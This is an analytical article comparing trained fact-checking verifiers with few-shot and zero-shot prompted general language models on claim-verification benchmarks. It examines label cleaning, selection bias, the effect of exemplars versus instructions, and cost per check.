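On CoverBench, the few-shot prompt helped some models slightly and hurt others. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the variety of material in the benchmark. Their exemplars include some tables, but nine examples can't represent every format. The result is consistent with the failed few-shot attempts of Jacovi and colleagues, and makes their decision to publish only zero-shot scores look more reasonable.

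SciFact scores fell for all 11 models in the breakdown. The dataset contributes only 90 items, so o1's loss of 3.4 points is about three items, and no single model's drop is strong evidence of a real decline. The drop across all 11 is stronger evidence, but the results aren't independent because the models saw the same items and exemplars. Most of the models already scored around 90 without exemplars, so they had little room to improve.

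Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best zero-shot model, gained nothing overall from the few-shot prompt, and it was probably the only model whose total score didn't improve. Its results on the ambiguous items suggest a reason. In the largest group of these, where the document gives incomplete or indirect information, o1 accepted 87% of the claims as supported with the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o accepted 83% and Claude accepted 58%. With the few-shot prompt, o1 fell to 60%, GPT-4o to 67% and Claude to 40%. MiniCheck, a verifier trained for the task, accepted 63%. The few-shot prompt made all three models stricter and brought o1 and GPT-4o close to MiniCheck's level, but Claude was already about that strict with the zero-shot prompt.

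If the original annotators were also fairly strict, examples that mainly convey a labelling convention should produce this pattern. The pattern doesn't prove that explanation, because a model may also be stricter when it reads more carefully.

### How many models overtake MiniCheck?

With a zero-shot prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only one of the 11 models that outscores MiniCheck on AggreFact with original labels, and it leads by 0.1 points. With nine examples in the prompt, o1, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and o3-mini outscore MiniCheck, and Claude drops just below it. The largest lead, o1's, is still only 1.3 points, or about 14 of 1,094 items, so it is safer to describe the best few-shot models as level with MiniCheck on these datasets than as better.

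These counts come from the first version of the paper. The February 2026 revision covers all 12 general models and has different scores for each group of datasets. In the revision, adding the nine examples raises the number of models that score above MiniCheck from one to five on the labels described as original, and from two to eight on the cleaned labels, with Claude 3.5 Haiku tied.

The two versions probably describe different stages of the cleaning. In the first version, MiniCheck's "original" group scores average 73.2 when weighted by the number of items, close to its score of 73.4 on the full set with original labels. In the revised version the average is about 77, close to a rough estimate of 77.7, calculated from the paper's other scores, for a test set without the ambiguous items but with the wrong labels still in place. The count of five therefore seems to come from a partly cleaned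 test set. The "cleaned" column of the first version has the same problem, since MiniCheck averages 77.8 there but scores 81.2 on ClearFacts, so the table above includes only the original labels.

By all of these counts, however, few-shot prompting raises several general models above MiniCheck on the kind of data in MiniCheck's own benchmark, and the number of such models grows as the labels get cleaner.

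### How the researchers cleaned the labels

Checking all 1,749 items by hand would have been slow. Each one took an annotator about four minutes, because many documents are long or technical, so two annotators would have needed more than 230 hours between them. Seo and colleagues used general models to narrow the search:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item with the zero-shot prompt and explained their verdicts.
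2. The researchers kept the items where at least one of the four disagreed with the human label. That was 40% of the set, or about 700 items.
3. GPT-4o mini, acting as three separate judges, read the dissenting model's reasoning. One judge asked whether it covered every part of the claim, another whether it led logically to the verdict, and another whether each step was sound. An item went forward only if all three approved, which left 344.
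4. Two of the paper's authors, from a group of five, read each of the 344 with the model's reasoning. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point in it was debatable.
5. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the researchers treated the human label as a mistake and reversed it. This happened 117 times. If both found the reasoning wrong and nothing debatable, the label stayed, which happened 68 times.
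6. The remaining 159 items became GrayFacts, a separate set of ambiguous cases.

The annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the items at first, and then reviewed many of the disagreements.

One of the 68 model errors involves a photographer who crept up on a lion. The article calls the lion "the hunter", and the claim says the camera's click alerted the lion to the hunter's presence, which would mean the lion was alerted to itself. o3-mini assumed that "the hunter" meant the photographer and accepted the claim. In another case, GPT-4o miscounted the patients in a vaccine trial and rejected a correct figure.

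In one ambiguous case, a betting company deleted an offensive tweet, and its spokesperson said it had been a joke and that no offence was meant. Readers will differ on whether the company apologised, and the datasets don't contain a rule for such cases. Another document gives the average weight of an American man as 197.9 pounds, and the claim is "around 198 pounds". The researchers classed this as numerical ambiguity, although most people would surely accept the claim.

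At this stage, Seo and colleagues compared nine verifiers, using zero-shot prompts for all the general models. MiniCheck ranked second on the original labels but fell to fifth on ClearFacts, which removes or relabels about 16% of the items. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and the two models that had learned from R1 also overtook it.

The researchers warn against applying that 16% to the original datasets, since they had filtered and rebalanced the data first. The true rate could be higher or lower.

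### Does the cleaning favour general models?

The procedure could correct a label only if at least one of the four general models had given a different verdict. If all four matched a wrong label and only MiniCheck differed, no person reviewed the item, and MiniCheck's correct verdict still counted as an error. All 117 corrections changed a label to a verdict that at least one of the four models had already given.

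The annotation process may have added to this, because the annotators read an argument for the model's answer but none for the original label, and a fluent argument is persuasive. Their instructions also encouraged them to consult ChatGPT when it would help, but warned them not to trust it fully.

Most of the corrections also made the labels more lenient. The set began with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims and ended with 897 supported and 693 unsupported, which implies that at least 69 of the 117 corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". In one set of news summaries, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21. The zero-shot general models were lenient too. Some of the old labels were surely wrong, but others may have followed a strict convention that the new annotators didn't share.

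Seo and colleagues recognised part of the problem and left the four models out of the ranking before and after cleaning. Some of the problem remains, because o1 and Claude were built from similar data by similar methods and probably share many of the four models' tendencies. The four models are also in the comparison of zero-shot and few-shot prompts on ClearFacts.

GrayFacts shows how strong such a selection effect can be. On its original labels, o1 scored 9.4 with the zero-shot prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, and MiniCheck had the highest score at 30.9. A coin flip would have scored far more than 9.4, so o1 systematically contradicted the labels. GrayFacts consists entirely of items whose labels a general model had already contradicted. The researchers suggest that datasets label ambiguous cases by different conventions. That is probably true, but the surprising ranking is mostly a result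 of how the set was chosen, so it is weak evidence of which verifier handles ambiguity best.

But the annotators sided with the original label against the model in 68 cases, so they weren't simply approving whatever they read. Labels were corrected only when two people agreed that nothing was debatable. Better models should also gain more when wrong labels are corrected, because they are more often right on those items.

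The original labels offer a way to test the main finding without any of this cleaning. Averaging the group scores by number of items gives these approximate totals for the whole set of 1,749:

| Model | Zero-shot, original labels | Nine exemplars, original labels |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.2 | not tested |

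The averages are close to the overall scores where the paper reports them (72.7 for zero-shot o1 and 73.4 for MiniCheck). Adding examples moves GPT-4o from about three points behind MiniCheck to about three ahead, and o1 from slightly behind to about four ahead, so the reversal doesn't depend on the new labels.

Few-shot prompting improves scores more here than on ClearFacts, by 6.0 points against 4.0 for GPT-4o. This makes sense because the four models that chose the items for checking used the zero-shot prompt. The cleaning therefore removed or reversed many of the labels that zero-shot models had got wrong, which left fewer errors that examples in the prompt could correct.

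The size of the lead over MiniCheck does depend on the cleaning. Few-shot o1 leads by about four points on the original labels and 7.5 on ClearFacts, and its true lead could be anywhere between those figures or somewhat outside them. Much of the four-point lead also comes from CoverBench and Hover. To settle the question, annotators who had seen no model's reasoning would have to relabel a random sample of all the items.

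Newer work has only partly filled this gap. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries, with a separate category for sentences that are true only with outside knowledge. In their example, a golf article says a player won a "green jacket", which supports a claim about winning the Masters only if the reader knows the custom. They adapted the error detector from Seo and colleagues but dropped the second round of judges because that round made the detector miss more errors. In the earlier study, those judges had also removed about half of the disputed items, so ClearFacts probably still contains wrong labels. Ding and colleagues add that the detector can't tell an ambiguous item from a mislabelled one, so annotators have to decide.

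With unclear sentences excluded, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5 in their test, while MiniCheck 7B reached 60.8. GPT-5's prompt contained the label definitions but no examples. GPT-5 was also one of five models whose disagreements triggered a review of a label, so the same concern applies. But people had labelled the sentences before that review, and DeepSeek-R1, which took no part in it, scored 79.3. The review alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between GPT-5 and MiniCheck 7B.

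Work on sending only the hard claims to an expensive model found a smaller gap. *Jev-as-a-Judge* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), as summarised in *GauntletScore* (2026), compared a decision model with a frontier model on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The two were statistically tied in accuracy but made different errors. With so few claims, a real difference of two or three points could easily go undetected, so the result is compatible with the small leads on AggreFact above.

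### ClearCheck and what training still adds

MiniCheck's main weakness in this study was claims that require several steps of reasoning. On the original labels it trailed few-shot o1 by about 13 points on CoverBench and 8 on Hover. Seo and colleagues thought better training data could narrow this gap, so they trained ClearCheck, a verifier with 8 billion parameters, to test this.

To make the data, Llama 3.1 405B extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, writes a question about it and answers it from another article. From the article on computers, for example, it might extract the fact that computers execute programs, write a question about what a program is, and find the answer in the article on computer programs. Repeating this produces a chain of facts, each with its own document, and the model writes a claim that draws on the whole chain. For unsupported claims, the researchers remove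 some of the documents or change a detail. As in MiniCheck's claim-to-document procedure, the labels follow mainly from how the items are built.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 25,200 of these items and 57,000 from ANLI, the entailment dataset that MiniCheck also used. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the target answers, once as a bare label and once with reasoning, and the 8B model learned to produce either. Training took about five hours on eight graphics cards. ClearCheck scored 83.8 on ClearFacts both with and without reasoning, so a user who doesn't need the reasoning can skip it and avoid generating most of the output.

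The same training on ANLI alone gave 81.1 for direct answers, so the synthetic data added 2.7 points. The increase was concentrated on CoverBench (58.5 to 66.0) and Hover (75.6 to 81.0), where the researchers had aimed to improve performance. A version of ClearCheck built on InternLM2.5 7B, MiniCheck's base model, scored 82.8 with direct answers, against MiniCheck's 81.2. Most of ClearCheck's advantage over MiniCheck therefore comes from its training rather than its base model.

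Because ClearCheck's base model is also one of the 12 general models, the study can separate what training adds from what a prompt can do:

| Llama 3.1 8B | ClearFacts | Original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.2 | 59.0 |
| Nine exemplars | 73.9 | about 66 |
| Fine-tuned (ClearCheck) | 83.8 | 73.6 |

The MiniCheck paper lacks this comparison, in which the few-shot and fine-tuned models start from the same weights and the exemplars come from the same kinds of data as the training set. On ClearFacts, the few-shot prompt accounts for 6.7 of the 16.6 points between the zero-shot base model and ClearCheck, or about 40%. Without the few-shot result, all 16.6 points would appear to come from training. Fine-tuning still beats the few-shot prompt by about ten points, which is a large gain, and by about seven points on the original labels.

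ClearCheck, an 8B verifier, scores 83.8, which is half a point above zero-shot GPT-4o (83.3) but 3.5 points below GPT-4o with nine examples in the prompt (87.3). With only the zero-shot baseline, a paper could have claimed that an 8B verifier outperforms GPT-4o. ClearCheck is about level with few-shot Qwen2.5 32B, which is four times its size and has to process nine worked examples on every call. For someone who needs millions of verdicts, that is a good reason to train a verifier, even if a frontier model would be more accurate.

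Nearly all of ClearCheck's lead over MiniCheck appears only after the labels were cleaned. On the original labels, ClearCheck scored 73.6 and MiniCheck 73.4. Llama 3.1 405B may be part of the reason, since it wrote ClearCheck's training answers and was also one of the four models that selected labels for review. A verifier that has learned to imitate its judgements could benefit from labels that were changed to agree with them. *FaithLens* (2025) and *InFi-Check* (2026) have since used both ClearCheck and MiniCheck 7B as baselines for new detectors. Researchers who do this should not assume that ClearCheck is the stronger of the two on every dataset.

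## Whether the examples or the instructions raised the scores

Seo and colleagues changed the instructions when they added nine examples to the prompt, so the examples may not explain GPT-4o's four-point gain. They took the zero-shot instructions from SAFE, an earlier system for checking long answers. The few-shot instructions are stricter about what counts as support. If the annotators were also strict, the stricter instructions alone could have raised the scores.

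### The two prompts side by side

| | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the claim if | the document strongly implies it, even without stating it | the document supports all the information in it |
| Reject the claim if | (no rule) | any information is missing or contradicted |
| Knowledge from outside the document | (no rule) | not allowed |
| Reasoning before the verdict | summarise the document, give the evidence if the claim is supported, restate the claim | mark each step as extraction, inference or conclusion |
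| Possible verdicts | attributable, not attributable, contradictory | the same three |
| Worked examples | none | nine, with written reasoning |

The zero-shot prompt requires evidence only when the claim is supported, and it doesn't tell the model to look for gaps. The few-shot prompt begins with the rule about missing information, though the model may still draw inferences as long as it marks them. A model that follows both sets of instructions closely should therefore accept fewer claims under the few-shot prompt, even without the examples.

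In one ambiguous example from GrayFacts, the document describes the sounds of the Araona language and includes a table of its 19 consonants. According to the claim, these include nasals, stops and fricatives, "as well as the Spanish ñ". The table contains ɲ, the phonetic symbol for the sound written as ñ in Spanish, but a reader has to know that already.

With the zero-shot prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini accepted the claim. It matched the number and types of consonants to the document, used its own knowledge of phonetic symbols for the ñ, and concluded that the document strongly supported the whole claim. In doing so, it applied the instructions fairly. The dataset's label must have been "unsupported", because the researchers reviewed only items where a model had disagreed with the label.

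A model that applied the few-shot instructions literally would reject the claim because, without outside knowledge to get from ɲ to ñ, one piece of information would be missing. An example that showed a true claim rejected because the document left out a link could have the same effect without a written rule. On the 32 ambiguous items that depend on outside knowledge, o3-mini accepted 26 with the zero-shot prompt and 14 with the few-shot prompt. Either the rule or the examples could explain the drop.

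*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes the two conventions behind such cases. Under a faithfulness rule, an answer fails if the reference text doesn't support every claim in it. Under a factual-correctness rule, it fails only if a claim is untrue or contradicts the reference. The Araona claim passes only under the factual-correctness rule.

### How much stricter the models became

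GrayFacts has 159 ambiguous items, so the number a model accepts is a rough measure of its strictness. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Seo and colleagues give for each type of ambiguity.

| Model | Accepted, zero-shot | Accepted, few-shot | Gain in macro F1 on ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 135 | 98 | 4.0 |
| o1 | 136 | 96 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 137 | about 119 | 4.0 |
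| Llama 3.3 70B | 138 | 112 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 135 | 126 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89 | 62 | none |
| MiniCheck 7B | 89 | not tested | |

GPT-4o was stricter with the few-shot prompt on every type of ambiguity. It accepted 56% to 67% of the items in each of the four main groups, compared with 83% to 91% with the zero-shot prompt. MiniCheck accepted 31% to 63%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already as strict as MiniCheck with the zero-shot prompt, which makes it the most informative case. If the few-shot prompt had mainly taught models to read documents more carefully, Claude's scores should have risen too, especially on claims that take several steps of reasoning, but its scores on those claims barely changed. The few-shot prompt most likely taught models a convention for labelling claims more than a skill. This is an inference from one model's results, and Seo and colleagues don't test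 it.

The other models fit this explanation less well. Gemini's shift was about half the size of GPT-4o's, yet both gained four points. Llama 3.3 70B gained the most but did not become the strictest. Either the prompt also helped in some other way, or strictness on ambiguous claims poorly predicts strictness on clear ones.

The selection of items for GrayFacts probably exaggerates the shift as well. The zero-shot models had evidently disagreed mostly with "unsupported" labels, so many of their acceptances were close calls, and almost any change to the prompt would have reversed some of them. But o1 was not used in the selection and still shifted by 40 items, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

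### What exemplars convey

An influential experiment gives a reason to doubt that the nine examples taught the models much about judging claims. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples and replaced the correct answers with random ones. They tested six models, including the original GPT-3, in two ways each, on up to 26 datasets that covered tasks such as inference and hate speech detection. Random answers lowered the scores of most models by 0 to 5 points, and examples with random answers still gave better results than no examples.

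Min and colleagues then varied the other parts of the exemplars. Replacing the texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. For models that predicted the label directly from the text, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Removing the pairing of text and label eliminated nearly all of the benefit. They concluded that exemplars mostly show a model which labels exist, what sort of text to expect and what an answer looks like.

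In the study by Seo and colleagues, the zero-shot prompt already supplied some of this by listing the three verdicts and specifying square brackets around the answer. The nine examples came from ANLI and from synthetic data, so they contained no text from the test datasets. If examples worked in 2025 as they did in 2022, these added little except the reasoning format and the convention.

*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) offers a way to check part of this. It divides the gain from exemplars into three parts:

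- answers that move from outside the set of allowed labels to inside it
- answers that use an allowed label but were previously in the wrong format
- answers that were usable all along and change from wrong to right

GPT-4o's percentages on GrayFacts all match whole numbers of items out of the full 159, so it seems to have returned a usable verdict for every item with both prompts. If it also did so on ClearFacts, its gain came entirely from changed verdicts rather than better formatting. Llama 3.1 8B's zero-shot percentages are possible only if about four verdicts are missing, so better formatting may explain some of its larger gain.

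Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) qualified the 2022 result in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They found that predictions almost always depend on the exemplars' labels, and that models can learn entirely new tasks from exemplars. But exemplars did not easily override preferences the model had acquired in pretraining. The average loss from random labels in the 2022 study was small, but Min and colleagues report that one model lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases.

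The mix of labels among the exemplars can matter even where the correctness of each label doesn't. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave eight exemplars that all had the same label to six small base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. On test items that needed the other label, accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced exemplars. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small instruction-trained models on inference, a task close to claim verification. Even the label of a single exemplar significantly affected most models' results.

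Six of the nine examples in Seo and colleagues' prompt end in a verdict that the test counts as "unsupported", while 56% of the claims in ClearFacts are supported. That imbalance could have made the models stricter, regardless of the instructions or the content of the examples, though frontier models are probably less sensitive to it than Liu's small models. Repeating the test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported examples would show how much the imbalance matters.

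### An experiment that would separate the causes

Separating the effect of the instructions from that of the examples requires testing lenient and strict instructions, each with and without examples. Seo and colleagues tested only two of these four combinations, lenient instructions without examples and strict instructions with nine. They also tried four other sets of examples, with which GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4. But those runs appear to have varied only the examples, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the instructions. The narrow range might mean that any reasonable set of examples gives the model the same information, or that the strict instructions produced most of the gain.

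The table below shows three possible outcomes. All of these scores are invented, and the first and last columns roughly match GPT-4o's real results.

| Invented outcome | Lenient, no examples | Strict, no examples | Lenient, nine examples | Strict, nine examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions matter most | 83 | 86 | 84 | 87 |
| Examples matter most | 83 | 84 | 86 | 87 |
| Either is nearly enough | 83 | 86 | 86 | 87 |

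If the four scores in a row are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the average effects are

$$\text{instructions} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(b-a)+(d-c)\big] \qquad \text{examples} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(c-a)+(d-b)\big]$$

and they add up to the total gain, $d-a$. In the first invented outcome the instructions are worth three points and the examples one, and in the second it is the other way round. In the third, each is worth two points on average, but that hides the overlap, because either change alone would give three of the four points. The quantity $d-b-c+a$ measures the overlap. It is zero in the first two outcomes and −2 in the third.

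If the instructions matter most, researchers can fix a weak baseline by adding a sentence or two to the zero-shot prompt. If the examples matter most, researchers have to choose and publish examples. If either alone is nearly enough, a carefully worded zero-shot prompt is already a fair baseline, and the dispute over examples matters much less than it seems.

The reasoning format also has to stay fixed, or it becomes a third possible cause. The simplest solution is to use the extraction, inference and conclusion steps in all four prompts, and then run the original zero-shot prompt separately to see what the format contributed. If two prompts differ in correctness on a tenth of the 1,590 items in ClearFacts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.8 points. A three-point effect would then be clear, but a one-point effect would not.

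### The closest existing tests

No published study seems to have tested all four combinations of with and without examples and with and without instructions on claims checked against documents. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*. They tested GPT-4 and three smaller models on natural language inference and on WiCE, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They compared prompts with neither label definitions nor examples, with definitions alone, and with both, but did not test examples alone.

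They also tested deliberately faulty definitions. One was too lenient, defining "entailment" to mean that a statement was possibly true given the text, when it should be necessarily true. GPT-4 scored 0.83 on the inference dataset with both the slightly wrong and the correct definitions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On WiCE it scored 0.32 with correct definitions, 0.31 with slightly wrong ones and only 0.13 with completely wrong ones. GPT-4 was clearly using the definitions, but a subtle error in them made almost no difference. This is some evidence that the instructions were not the only cause of the later gains, although the inference dataset consists of short, simple items on which strictness may rarely matter.

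*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares default instructions with a flexible version that accepts equivalent wording and a strict version that requires each criterion to be met completely and explicitly. The weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of instructions, so the instructions may explain more of the gain for Llama 3.1 8B than for o1.

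Fuller instructions can still help. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), adding the human annotators' original guidelines to a minimal prompt substantially improved every model on every dataset. Such guidelines explain far more of a label convention than the few lines Seo and colleagues changed. But more text doesn't always help. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), short illustrations in a judge's criteria raised its agreement with people by 3–4%, while automatic rewriting, which added qualifiers and examples, lowered it by 15–20%.

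Two studies have tested definitions and examples separately and together on tasks other than verification. One of them, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), used political texts. The table gives Llama 3.3 70B's F1 scores on the test sets, weighted by how common each label is.

| Texts | Label names only | Definitions | Examples | Definitions and examples |
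|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms | 44.3 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| Protest reports | 66.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Reports of political violence | 59.1 | 70.4 | 80.5 | 80.6 |

On the reports of violence, adding definitions raised the score by 11.3 points when the prompt had only label names, but by just 0.1 points when it already had examples. The benefits of definitions and examples seem to overlap, with examples helping more. On the other two datasets, adding definitions to a prompt with examples lowered the score.

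The same study also tested conflicts between definitions and examples. The researchers attached every definition to a different label and measured how well Mistral 7B followed the new scheme. Its F1 was about 2 when the examples kept their old labels and between 49 and 70 when the examples used the new ones. For this small model, written definitions had almost no effect when the examples contradicted them.

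These results don't transfer directly to a fixed set of nine examples, because Mishra and colleagues searched the training data for the 8 to 20 examples most similar to each text. On the party platforms and reports of violence, taking the most common label among those examples recovered 74–93% of Mistral's gain, without using a language model for the final decision. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons. The researchers also caution that the instructions were worded differently in the definitions-only and examples-only prompts, so even this design doesn't separate the causes completely.

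The other study is about toxic messages, so it is closer to the work of a safety verifier. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models either the name of the task alone or the name with a definition, four examples, or both. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt refinement corrected 34.8% of the zero-shot errors. That pooled figure doesn't separate the effect of definitions from that of examples, but it shows that many errors remained after the prompts were improved.

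They also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a message toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were more similar tended to label that dataset more accurately (partial correlation of 0.41, controlling for the dataset). This supports the idea that a model can do well because its own convention happens to match the annotators', as Claude's may have done on the fact-checking data.

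### The zero-shot baseline was still too low

GPT-4o's zero-shot baseline was four points too low, whatever raised its score. The gain can't be attributed to the nine examples alone, because no one has measured GPT-4o with the strict instructions but no examples. The best guess from the neighbouring studies is that the effects of the two changes overlap, since both can convey the annotators' standard to a model. Min and colleagues similarly wrote in 2022 that instructions and examples probably play largely the same role.

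The cause of the gain also affects how much Seo and colleagues' result implies about *MiniCheck*, whose zero-shot prompt was already close to the strict instructions. If the strict wording caused most of the gain, examples might have added only a point or so to GPT-4's score in 2024. If the examples caused it, that score may have been several points too low.

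## Three recent detectors that outscored prompted models

Between December 2025 and October 2026, three more papers reported that a trained detector outscored prompted general models. Unlike the MiniCheck paper, all three include some few-shot scores, but the choice of model, prompt or test data in each paper limits what can be concluded from those scores.

### FaithLens and GPT-5.2

*FaithLens* presents a verifier with 8 billion parameters that gives both a verdict on a claim and a short explanation. The paper reports that the verifier outperforms GPT-5.2 and o3 on 12 tasks.

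They started from the training data for FactCG, the small verifier by Lei and colleagues, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for 35,554 of the items. Three filters then reduced the set to 11,929:

1. The first removed items where DeepSeek's verdict differed from the original label.
2. The second removed items whose explanation didn't make Llama 3.1 8B more confident in the right label.
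3. The third tested each item as an exemplar. The researchers put it in a prompt ahead of each of ten varied items, and kept it only if it made Llama more confident in the right label for at least five of them.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining data, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 16,714 further items, each of which it answered seven times. It was rewarded for the right verdict, the right format, and an explanation that led a Llama 3.1 8B without this training to the right verdict.

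The test covers 12 datasets, the 11 in LLM-AggreFact plus Hover, in the cleaned version by Seo and colleagues. The scores below are macro F1, averaged over the datasets with equal weight. All the general models had a zero-shot prompt.

| Model | Macro F1 | Cost of about 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens 8B | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
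| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.6 | $14.50 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 80.7 | not given |
| ClearCheck 8B | 80.1 | not given |
| o1 | 76.8 | $140.60 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |

FaithLens leads GPT-5.2 by 0.3 points, or three to four verdicts out of roughly 1,260. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the datasets, FaithLens scored higher on four, and they tied on Hover. FaithLens has the higher average mainly because of two datasets of about 90 items each, one of news summaries (79.0 against 72.7) and one of council meetings (87.2 against 79.8). It is safer to call the two models level, which is still remarkable for an 8B model.

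The prompts also differed. The general models used the lenient zero-shot prompt from Seo and colleagues, while FaithLens used MiniCheck's strict wording in both training and testing. Only the strict wording matches LLM-AggreFact's rule on partial support.

An appendix reports few-shot scores for two of the general models, using the examples from Seo and colleagues. GPT-4o rose from 76.1 to 82.5 and o1 from 76.8 to 85.1. The researchers call FaithLens's remaining advantage "substantial", but it is only 1.3 points over o1. They didn't give examples to GPT-5.2, which would need to gain only 0.4 points to take the lead. It might gain nothing, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the earlier study.

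### Why GPT-4o and o1 scored so low

The scores for GPT-4o and o1 are well below those Seo and colleagues report. The last two columns below show their detailed results averaged over the same 12 cleaned datasets.

| Model | FaithLens paper, zero-shot | FaithLens paper, few-shot | Seo and colleagues, zero-shot | Seo and colleagues, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 88.3 |
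| o1 | 76.8 | 85.1 | 84.5 | 90.3 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 80.7 | | 85.1 | |

FaithLens says it copied the scores of any model that Seo and colleagues had already tested. These scores appear to date from before the cleaning was finished. On Hover, for example, GPT-4o scores 73.6 in the FaithLens table, while Seo and colleagues list 73.2 before cleaning and 78.2 after.

The dataset sizes support the same conclusion. FactCheck-GPT, one of the 12 datasets, had 100 items before cleaning and 92 after. GPT-4o's zero-shot score on it is 86.0 and o1's is 85.0, which match 14 and 15 errors in 100 items but no whole number of errors in 92. FaithLens's own score of 92.4 matches seven errors in 92. Most likely, FaithLens was tested on the cleaned dataset, while the copied scores come from a version that still contained the ambiguous items.

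One result doesn't fit this explanation. FaithLens also tested the general models with a modified prompt that asks for an explanation, so it can't have copied those scores. GPT-4o got 75.7 and o1 got 76.9, about the same as before. Either that run also used the older test data or something else lowered the scores, and neither paper gives enough information to tell which.

If the label versions do differ, GPT-4o and o1 with nine examples would outscore FaithLens on the cleaned data by about two and four points respectively, though both models date from 2024. FaithLens's lead over MiniCheck would shrink from 5.7 points to 1.3. The comparisons with GPT-5.2, o3 and GPT-4.1 would not change, because those scores come from the FaithLens paper's own runs.

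The few-shot gains in the appendix may also be overstated. GPT-4o's score on Hover rises by 11.8 points, from 73.6 to 85.4, but 85.4 is exactly the few-shot score that Seo and colleagues report on the cleaned labels. Some of the rise therefore probably comes from a change of labels between the two columns. The same is true of o1.

The effect of training is easier to establish. The paper reports that FaithLens scored 30.1 points higher than its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 56.3 with a zero-shot prompt. With nine examples in the prompt, the base model averaged 74.1 on these datasets in tests by Seo and colleagues, which leaves about 12 points attributable to training. In the FaithLens study, ordinary fine-tuning on all 52,268 available items gave 79.1, so the filters, explanations and reinforcement learning added 7.3 points while using little more than half of the data. This finding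 doesn't depend on any frontier model's score.

FaithLens matches zero-shot GPT-5.2 for less than 1% of the price, but this baseline is too weak to show that FaithLens is more accurate than GPT-5.2.

### What exemplars add to the bill

One could defend the missing few-shot score by arguing that nobody who needs a cheap verifier would deploy GPT-5.2, especially with a longer prompt. The FaithLens paper makes a similar point about o1, noting that FaithLens runs at about 0.1% of o1's inference cost.

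The costs in the table work out to about $0.08 per thousand checks for FaithLens, $1.00 for DeepSeek-V3.2, $12.75 for GPT-5.2 and $117 for o1. The FaithLens figure assumes a GPU costs $0.80 an hour and excludes training.

The cost of adding exemplars is simple to estimate. If they make the prompt 1,000 tokens longer, a thousand checks use a million more input tokens. Each 1,000 tokens of exemplars therefore adds the provider's price for a million input tokens to the cost of a thousand checks:

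$$\text{added cost per 1,000 checks} = \frac{\text{exemplar tokens}}{1{,}000} \times \text{price per million input tokens}$$

Suppose that nine exemplars with written reasoning take 3,000 tokens and that the provider charges $2 per million input tokens. The exemplars would then raise the cost of a thousand checks with GPT-5.2 from $12.75 to $18.75. Many providers charge less for text repeated at the start of every prompt, as exemplars usually are, so the real increase could be much smaller.

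At that price, running few-shot GPT-5.2 once on FaithLens's whole test would cost about $23. High running costs are a good reason not to deploy a model on millions of claims, but they hardly matter for a single evaluation.

Buyers need a few-shot evaluation of GPT-5.2 to judge whether FaithLens, the cheaper verifier, is good enough. If, per thousand checks, few-shot GPT-5.2 made 20 fewer mistakes than FaithLens and cost $18.67 more, each mistake avoided would cost about 93 cents. A publisher of medical advice might pay that, but a laboratory that needs a hundred million verdicts to train a model would not. If both models made the same number of mistakes, buyers would have no reason to pay more for GPT-5.2. They can't tell from the zero-shot score which case applies.

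The cost objection is also weaker for cheaper general models. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored two points below FaithLens at about a dollar per thousand checks, and it also had the lenient prompt without examples. Adding a few examples to the prompt might have closed the gap without any training, at a price many users could afford.

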